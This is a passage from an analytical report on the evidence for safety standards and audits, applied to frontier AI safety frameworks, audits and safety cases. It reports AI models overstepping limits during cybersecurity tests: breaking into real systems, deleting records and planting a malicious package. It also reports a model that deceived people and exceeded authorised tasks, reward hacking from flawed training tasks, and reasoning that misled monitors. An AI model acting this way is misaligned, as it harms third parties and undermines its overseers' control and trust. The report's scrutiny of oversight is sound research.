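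In the 2014 draft, Li and colleagues suggest that companies already had good reasons to prevent accidents, so an auditor added no pressure. They also found no significant benefit from the programme as a whole between 1995 and 2010. The early gains may have faded, or other chemical companies may have caught up.

But the study could easily have missed a useful effect. The draft used a larger sample of 1,460 facilities, but it included only 150 accidents in 16 years, about 55 of them at Responsible Care plants. If those were spread evenly over time, only about 20 happened after the audits began. Researchers would need hundreds of accidents to detect a one-fifth reduction, the size of the effect Viswanathan and colleagues found for injuries. The association had also approved the requirement in 2002, so some plants may have improved in preparation before 2005. The method would then count those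 improvements in the period before the audits and understate the audits' effect.

Pollution is easier to measure because plants report their emissions every year, but the results don't make a much better case for audits. According to Li and colleagues, early members tended to pollute more than non-members, and one working paper found that members cut pollution more after outside certification began. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, which covers 821 plants over the same years, found no discernible effect on average.

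### Frequent injuries and rare disasters

A regulator who approves a chemical plant's shutdown system or an aircraft's flight controls mainly wants to prevent disasters, not cuts and falls. If good management prevents both, a standard that reduces common injuries should also make disasters less likely. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*, tested this idea by matching injury records with reports of chemical accidents at 1,086 American facilities between 1996 and 2000.

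After adjusting for the chemicals on site, Elliott and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a facility's injury rate and its risk of a major accident. They counted an accident as major if it involved a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage. Before the adjustment, facilities that had a major accident averaged 2.6 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 3.5 at the others. The reason for this difference seems to be the type of work. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively few hazardous chemicals, while petrochemical plants are the opposite. There was a hint that facilities with very high injury rates also had more chemical accidents that hurt people, but no sign that a low injury rate meant a low risk of a major accident.

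Only 53 of the facilities had a major accident, so the analysis could have missed a moderate link. But the result fits what investigators found after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. The investigating panel, quoted by Elliott and colleagues, concluded that BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions at its refineries, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". The improvement may even have made things worse by drawing attention away from the larger hazard.

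A South African public inquiry into mine safety reached a similar conclusion in 1995. Many South African mines used star ratings like NOSA's. As Hedlund recounts, the inquiry accepted that such systems might have helped at some mines, but said that very large disasters had continued at highly rated ones. It saw no perceptible effect on deaths and major injuries across the industry and found "no basis for encouraging" the systems. Earlier research had found that reported injuries at top-rated mines fell while deaths stayed level, which suggested that the mines were reporting a smaller share of their injuries. Another study found no link between stars and accident rates, but Hedlund points out that most mines had four or five stars by then, so the ratings varied little.

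Disasters at certified sites are, on their own, weak evidence that a standard has failed. OHSAS 18001 had 56,251 certificates in 2009, according to Lo and colleagues. If each certificate covered one site, and certification halved a site's chance of a disaster from one in 10,000 a year to one in 20,000, there would still be almost three disasters a year at certified sites.

Some cases show how little an auditor may have checked. In 2012, a fire at a textile factory in Karachi killed at least 262 workers, trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a labour standard that covers health and safety. After a death at a Swedish plant, the certification company DNV said it had certified only that a management system existed, not that anyone was using it.

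The workplace studies give some support to the idea that a process standard with outside auditors can change what an organisation does and reduce its everyday failures. Certification might similarly reduce a software company's total number of defects, but the few dangerous ones, like the 25 in Bishop's SIL 1 project, may have different causes from the rest. A company with records from many projects could check whether the ones with the fewest harmless faults also had the fewest dangerous ones.

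## What AI safety frameworks promise and how they have fared

Developers write AI safety frameworks to prevent disasters, and the worst disasters they describe, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, haven't happened. Researchers therefore can't compare disasters before and after a company adopted a framework, as they compared injuries before and after OHSAS 18001 certification. They can still examine what the frameworks promise, and what companies decided and what went wrong while the frameworks were in force.

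### Following one risk from threshold to decision

Every major framework covers biological and chemical weapons, so they are a good risk to follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets one threshold at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

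The policy doesn't name a test or score that would show a model has reached this threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its prespecified evaluations with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often to fix in advance. Under the current version, staff present their evidence in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

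Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards for this risk. These include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), controls on which trusted users are exempt from the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, afterwards. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

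If all of this goes well, a developer should be able to make a strong case that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

This claim is much vaguer than the failure rate attached to a safety integrity level, which is hard to demonstrate but has a definite meaning. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by a small group is one in 1,000 without the model and one in 800 with it. Nothing in the policy determines whether that increase is significant, and nobody could measure it. Anthropic avoids the unsupported numbers that critics of IEC 61508 complain about, but an outsider has little chance of showing that the company's claim is false.

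OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also tracks biological and chemical capabilities, along with cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. At Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, found the structure more sensible than before. But it objected that the framework generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

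Under the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. A safety case makes the argument more explicit, but the company still needs evidence that the safeguards stop the harm. At all three companies, the people who want to release the model also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

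### What the law requires

Frameworks began as voluntary documents but have since become a foundation for laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), but it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

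The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. A provider can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice and giving the AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for risk management. Signatories must define in advance which risks they will accept, and they may proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

Neither SB 53 nor the code sets a maximum level of risk that every developer must stay below. A regulator can mostly check conformance, meaning whether a developer wrote down a sensible process and followed it. A law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less.

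Some companies have written separate documents for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the Californian and European rules. The company said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also handles SB 53's definitions in a separate compliance framework. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that this document is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contains nothing binding about models Anthropic uses internally. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility.

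A company may have good reasons for a separate legal document, such as different definitions of catastrophic risk. But even if frameworks are now legally enforceable, a court may not be able to enforce the company's strongest promises.

### Twelve frameworks scored against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI made the most detailed comparison of what the frameworks say. They scored 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. For each score on a criterion, they gave the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

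Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice that any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion. The table breaks these figures down.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
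| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve most in governance by copying existing practices, perhaps because they can borrow practices such as audits from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. The industry's best practices score lowest in risk analysis, where they fall well short of what the researchers wanted.

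Some of the weakest areas matter a great deal for the claim that a framework lowers risk. Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, since their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most frameworks described research that might produce safeguards against loss of control over a model, rather than safeguards the company would use. Many also said that the company "may consider" an action such as pausing development, which does not commit it to act.

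These scores measure how closely a document matches the researchers' definition of good practice. The researchers took their criteria from a proposal that draws on nuclear power, aviation and finance. Siméon Campos co-wrote that proposal and also worked on the study. Those industries are a reasonable source of ideas, but much of their practice rests on experience and judgement, as the evidence on DO-178 and IEC 61508 shows. A framework could include every one of these practices and score 100%, yet still not reduce harm if the practices don't work for AI.

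The researchers say they scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company would score well for promising outside tests for unknown risks even if it ran them badly, and would get no credit for excellent tests that its framework didn't mention. The scores also predate Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026, so the 34% doesn't apply to the version now in force.

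The study is still useful for judging the frameworks as written. If a framework doesn't define tolerable risk, even a diligent auditor can't establish that the company stayed within it.

### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's Risk Reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says there is limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice. It also warns that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Since the report came out in February, several companies have disclosed much more about what happened when they applied their frameworks.

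The most thorough public risk assessments are Anthropic's. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low, up from very low in the February report. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment.

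METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

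The agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the framework works. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan without being caught, the risk is low whether or not the safeguards would have stopped it. Under Anthropic's policy, the case for safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". But capabilities keep improving, and each new model weakens this part of the case. Anthropic then has to rely more on its alignment tests and monitoring, the parts METR trusted least.

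Doubts about the methods matter so much because the same test result can leave very different levels of risk. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw, and its tests find nothing. If the tests would detect such a flaw 95% of the time, the chance of a flaw falls to about 0.6%. If they would detect it only half the time, the chance is still 5.3%. The company would write "no evidence of a serious flaw" in both cases, so a reader would need to know the detection rate to tell them apart.

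Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. The review is good evidence that informed outsiders found the argument weak, but it doesn't independently measure the risk.

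Reviewers have since had better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, to narrow the gap between what it knows and what evaluators know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used extensive private data to examine a different risk, that AI could automate AI research and greatly speed up progress. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

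A threshold helps only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic's main threshold for automated research is crossed if a model can replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and AI plausibly helped cause the doubling. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and efficiency together normally improve by a factor of nine in a year, a doubled pace would mean a factor of 81. The company clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July. It decided, for instance, that the threshold wouldn't be crossed if AI was only making up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

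Outsiders will also struggle to check METR's conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

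In May, METR (2026) had also accepted a conclusion more readily than the reasons for it, judging that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support what it said about automated research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the problem is wider than one company. She says that developers don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk" that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on alignment tests.

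### Models that OpenAI held back

A framework can prevent harm only if it sometimes changes what a company does. Test results have done so at least twice at OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, the company paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after internal evaluations showed significant progress in programming and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the model had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even before release.

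In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

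This is good evidence that the tests weren't a formality, because withholding a nearly finished model is expensive and OpenAI's competitors were releasing theirs. The written framework's contribution is much less clear. Deception isn't one of its three tracked categories, so the August pause followed more directly from a published threshold than the September decision did. Jain cited company standards, and a company with careful managers might have shelved the same model without publishing a framework. This is the third-factor problem again, with careful managers in place of careful developers.

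No one knows whether the model would have caused serious harm or only annoyed its users if OpenAI had released it. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). If OpenAI had fixed the causes of the deception, the tests worked as intended. If it had just trained the model until it passed, the new model might have the same problem in situations the tests don't cover. To find out which happened, researchers would need tests that OpenAI's training hadn't influenced.

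The August pause was also limited. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #181* that Astra was still on track for wide release despite its Critical rating. That is consistent with the framework, which allows the release of dangerous models if the safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI itself judges whether they are.

Incidents can change a company's behaviour as well. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) attributed this to an incident in July, when an AI agent under test surprised OpenAI by hacking another AI company, Hugging Face. The framework hadn't led OpenAI to make these changes before the incident.

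### Tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure of that incident led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, described three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January.

All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before release. An outside partner had built them as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model attacks a practice target to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal when measuring what a model can do.

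In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

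Several layers of protection failed or were missing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this effort had left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards.

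Anthropic's alignment audits before release hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe either. In a longer analysis in September, Anthropic said it had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted targets. As with the Warsaw landing and the Qantas dive, nobody had imagined that combination of circumstances. This gap in testing also matters for the August Risk Report, which relies partly on an alignment assessment to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. Anthropic doesn't regard these incidents as a new kind of misalignment.

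Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within six weeks. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. According to Calvin, it also sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, saying that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models pursued their tasks recklessly. In experiments, giving Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real didn't meaningfully change its behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous.

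Both explanations are partly right. A properly sealed environment would have prevented the break-ins whatever the models were inclined to do. But blaming the configuration implies only that the company needs better containment, while blaming the model implies that its alignment training and alignment tests both fell short. As with HSE's control-system incidents, naming a single primary cause would hide part of what went wrong.

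The harm was small compared with the catastrophes that the Responsible Scaling Policy is meant to prevent, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. Anthropic also argues that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where other safeguards apply. When it tested those safeguards on the incidents, the classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked the three main ones, and its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning misled them too.

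Anthropic's disclosure of these incidents does not show that it is less safe than companies that have disclosed nothing. It had the highest score in the study of 12 frameworks, and it found the incidents because it looked for them. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records. A much broader search covered 481 million records, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case as serious. A company that never searched would have no incidents to disclose, so a simple count of disclosed incidents would penalise the companies that search most thoroughly.

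The incidents also led to some of the best evidence on whether a particular step works. Anthropic tries to remove training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, because it suspects that they teach models to pursue high scores by any means. During a month-long freeze on changes to its training tasks in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of them for some kind of defect. To test how defective tasks affect a model, it deliberately trained one on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

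This experiment is close to the comparison that researchers on DO-178 never managed to make, because it tests the same model with and without the bad training tasks. It supports the idea that checking training tasks prevents some dangerous behaviour. But training on 80 bad tasks is far more extreme than letting a few slip past reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the checks help in normal training. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

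Newer models did better on tests that recreate the incidents. In one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about assuming that this improvement carries over to real systems. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true in these tests.

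### Commitments that companies missed or changed

The incidents caused harm without any obvious breach of a published promise. There are also cases of the opposite kind, in which a company broke its own rules with no visible harm. In its public log of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four departures from the policy's first year:

- It finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
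- It replaced the autonomy tests that the policy specified without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- In one domain, the evaluations weren't designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic replied that all four departures posed minimal risk, and that the delay had allowed for better tests. This is believable for the three-day delay. The other departures are more worrying, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full abilities could make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating a model's abilities was low. It responded by tracking its compliance better and making the rules more flexible, such as by extending the interval between evaluations to six months.

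A company that writes its own framework can always restore conformance by changing the text. Sometimes it should, for example when it discovers that a rule forces staff to rush their tests. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of safeguards by the time it had models at the current one, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. Stelling and colleagues found several revisions across the industry that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They noted that outsiders then can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

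The largest change is in when Anthropic commits to pause. Under its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI explains. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits to delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

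Anthropic argues that one company's pause could make the world less safe, because if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This might be true, but it depends on how much a pause would influence competitors and governments, which nobody has measured. Under the policy, Anthropic would still "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. But in a close race, when a company would be most tempted to skip a safeguard, Anthropic no longer has a binding commitment to stop unless its competitors are demonstrably careful.

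In October, Calvin criticized the company for this change, among other things. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility and said Anthropic had done many things for safety at a high commercial cost, such as supporting SB 53 and building strong biological safeguards. Mowshowitz accepted that these had been costly. These actions suggest that Anthropic's leaders care about safety, but someone deciding whether to rely on the framework also needs to know what it would require of less careful leaders.

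The new policy does require more openness. Anthropic must report noteworthy cases in which its practice differed from what an earlier Risk Report had described. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses disclosed in the company's August report. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In others, Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which could teach them to hide what they are doing. These weren't necessarily breaches of the policy, but outsiders would probably not have learned of them without such reports.

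Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, which will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A review like this in 2024 should have caught the evaluation that was three days late. One in 2026 might not have covered that year's break-ins, because Anthropic could have published every Risk Report on time and obtained every approval while a model in a badly configured test attacked a real company.

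## How far to rely on AI safety frameworks that have not been validated

Nobody knows how much AI safety frameworks reduce harm, yet governments are writing laws around them and companies use them to decide which models to release. So people have to decide how far to trust the frameworks before good evidence exists. Some researchers want AI companies to adopt risk-management practices from older industries. Others want independent audits, or want to require developers to argue in detail that each system is safe. A smaller group thinks companies shouldn't build the most capable models at all while assurance is this weak.

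### Borrowing from older industries

Researchers often treat the FAA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as possible blueprints for AI oversight, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Both agencies are appealing examples because airlines and nuclear plants have been managing serious risks for decades, while AI companies have been writing safety frameworks only since 2023.

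*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta in detail with international standards such as ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. It found that the frameworks often do not explain basic matters, including what the company means by risk and why it chose its thresholds.

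In the standards, risk depends on how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. Most frameworks set thresholds by what a model can do, without considering how likely harm is, so readers can't tell whether a company's thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks represent similar risks. Ziosi and colleagues want companies to connect thresholds to the likelihood of harm, check whether their existing safeguards work, and estimate how much risk remains. They also want companies to list in advance the possible responses to a bad result, such as strengthening safeguards, withholding a release or ending development.

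Standards bodies could learn from the frameworks too. Some frameworks include procedures for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 doesn't explicitly address, and several provide for outside testing, which the standards rarely mention.

A second Oxford study, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), looks at safety schemes that companies join voluntarily. It argues that industry groups were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and draws four lessons from each industry using incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. Its recommendations are partly for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The forum already has a voluntary agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

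Both industries have impressive safety records. In 2024, airlines had 46 accidents, seven of them fatal, or 1.13 accidents per million flights, according to International Air Transport Association figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. Someone who flew every day would go 15,871 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. The foundation's own database, which uses different definitions, lists 132 accidents for the same year, 15 of them fatal. Gizmodo's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation* credits the aviation record partly to shared data, and suggests that AI companies form a group like the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which American airlines, manufacturers and regulators work together.

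The nuclear counterpart is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. In April 2026, the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that today's levels of safety "are possible because of what INPO does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

Critics can answer that the practices AI companies would import are themselves largely untested. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standards as "validated through decades of application", and CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* refers to frameworks that "have made" nuclear energy and aviation so safe. But decades of use aren't a test of whether a practice works, as the dispute over DO-178 shows. INPO's effect is also hard to test, because there is no group of American utilities outside it to compare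 with its members.

Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These results are better evidence than the absence of accidents, because shutdowns are common enough to count. They still don't establish that INPO made a meltdown less likely, since BP's injury rates also improved before the Texas City explosion.

When Camacho wrote, only one of the nine companies in a US government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. If several stay out, researchers may be able to compare them with the companies that join, though the reactors will differ and more careful companies may be more likely to join.

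Trust in the industry's practices is already affecting other protections. To defend plans to reduce NRC inspections, Nieh has argued that the industry's safety culture is very strong. If that culture depends partly on the inspections, fewer inspections could weaken it.

Supporters of borrowing established risk-management methods can reply that companies have to manage risk somehow, and that the obvious faults of a method used for decades have at least had time to appear. That is a good reason to take measures that are easy to adopt, such as making one senior manager accountable for risk, but a much weaker reason to let a company release a dangerous model because it follows ISO 31000.

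### Sending in auditors

Outsiders need to know whether a company follows whatever rules it adopts. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed that independent experts should check companies' safety claims and practices, with secure access to confidential information. They argue that published information isn't enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret and an incentive to make themselves look good.

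Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still be wrong about the company's overall risk. A well-protected public chatbot may distract auditors from a riskier model that staff use internally. Someone may change a filter or connect a new tool after the auditors leave. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company with a secure public service may also store the model on poorly protected computers. Anthropic's break-ins support examining the whole company, because they began in test environments that an audit of the public product might never have covered.

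Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; concealment |
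| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practices; selective reporting of favourable tests | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

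They recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible but might become so during 2027 if investment began soon.

The main weakness of the proposal is that an audit can confirm that a company followed its rules without showing that the rules work. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for each level. At level 2, the auditors have reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At level 4, tamper-resistant records show that it obeyed agreed restrictions on training. A company could receive both conclusions even if its release procedure and the restrictions do little to prevent harm.

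The numbers could also mislead people. A higher level means that the auditors are more certain of their findings, which could be that a company's safeguards are very poor. A customer who knows that SIL 4 is the most demanding integrity level might well assume that a level 4 audit means a safer company.

Audits can prevent more incidents when the rules they enforce are more effective. Suppose a framework would prevent 40% of serious incidents if a company always followed it, but the company follows it only three-quarters of the time. If the benefit is proportional to how often the company follows the framework, it prevents 30% of incidents, and audits that ended the lapses would raise this to 40%. If always following the framework prevented only 2% of incidents, the same audits would raise the share prevented from 1.5% to 2%.

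Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors need meaningful standards, but warn that audits could turn into box-ticking. They cite Enron and Wirecard, whose financial auditors failed to prevent catastrophic frauds. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) similarly draws on nuclear power to argue that AI rules should reward serious engagement with new risks over "superficial adherence to predetermined safety procedures".

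Supporters of auditing have two good replies. The first is that auditors would run their own tests, try to defeat the safeguards and choose their own measures of success, as well as read documents. The second is that British and American government testers have already found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This shows that outside scrutiny can change a product, though nobody knows how much harm those problems would have done if left unfixed.

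Audits would also make it easier to find out whether frameworks work, because researchers would no longer have to take a company's word for which rules it follows.

Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could carry out such audits, so they have some stake in the outcome. But they are fairly open about the conflicts of interest that auditors would face, and want to find ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit.

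### Arguing from the particular system

An audit starts from the company's rules, while a safety case gives reasons to believe that a system is safe enough for a certain use. A developer who has to write a safety case therefore can't simply list completed steps. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that such cases could help both developers and regulators, though more work is needed before they can strongly influence decisions.

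Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have gone furthest in applying this idea to AI frameworks. They were among the first to propose structured safety cases, so they are hardly neutral, but they also criticise how people use them. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the traditional engineering of a critical system in eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse the hazards, set safety requirements, and check that these deal with every hazard. They then specify how the system will work, verify that the finished system meets its safety requirements, and assemble the overall argument that it is safe.

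Bloomfield and Rushby, like Daniels, blame accidents involving modern aircraft on unsafe requirements rather than verification failures. The early steps therefore deserve the most attention in AI, but Bloomfield and Rushby found that AI frameworks neglect them.

Bloomfield and Rushby begin by asking what the system is. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because the hazards depend on where and how people use it. The same AI model might draft emails in one company and control a chemical plant in another. Its developer can't analyse the hazards of every use, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest analysing a set of representative applications in detail. They would also include in the analysis the people who use the system and the way the developer distributes updates, since a bad update can reach every customer at once.

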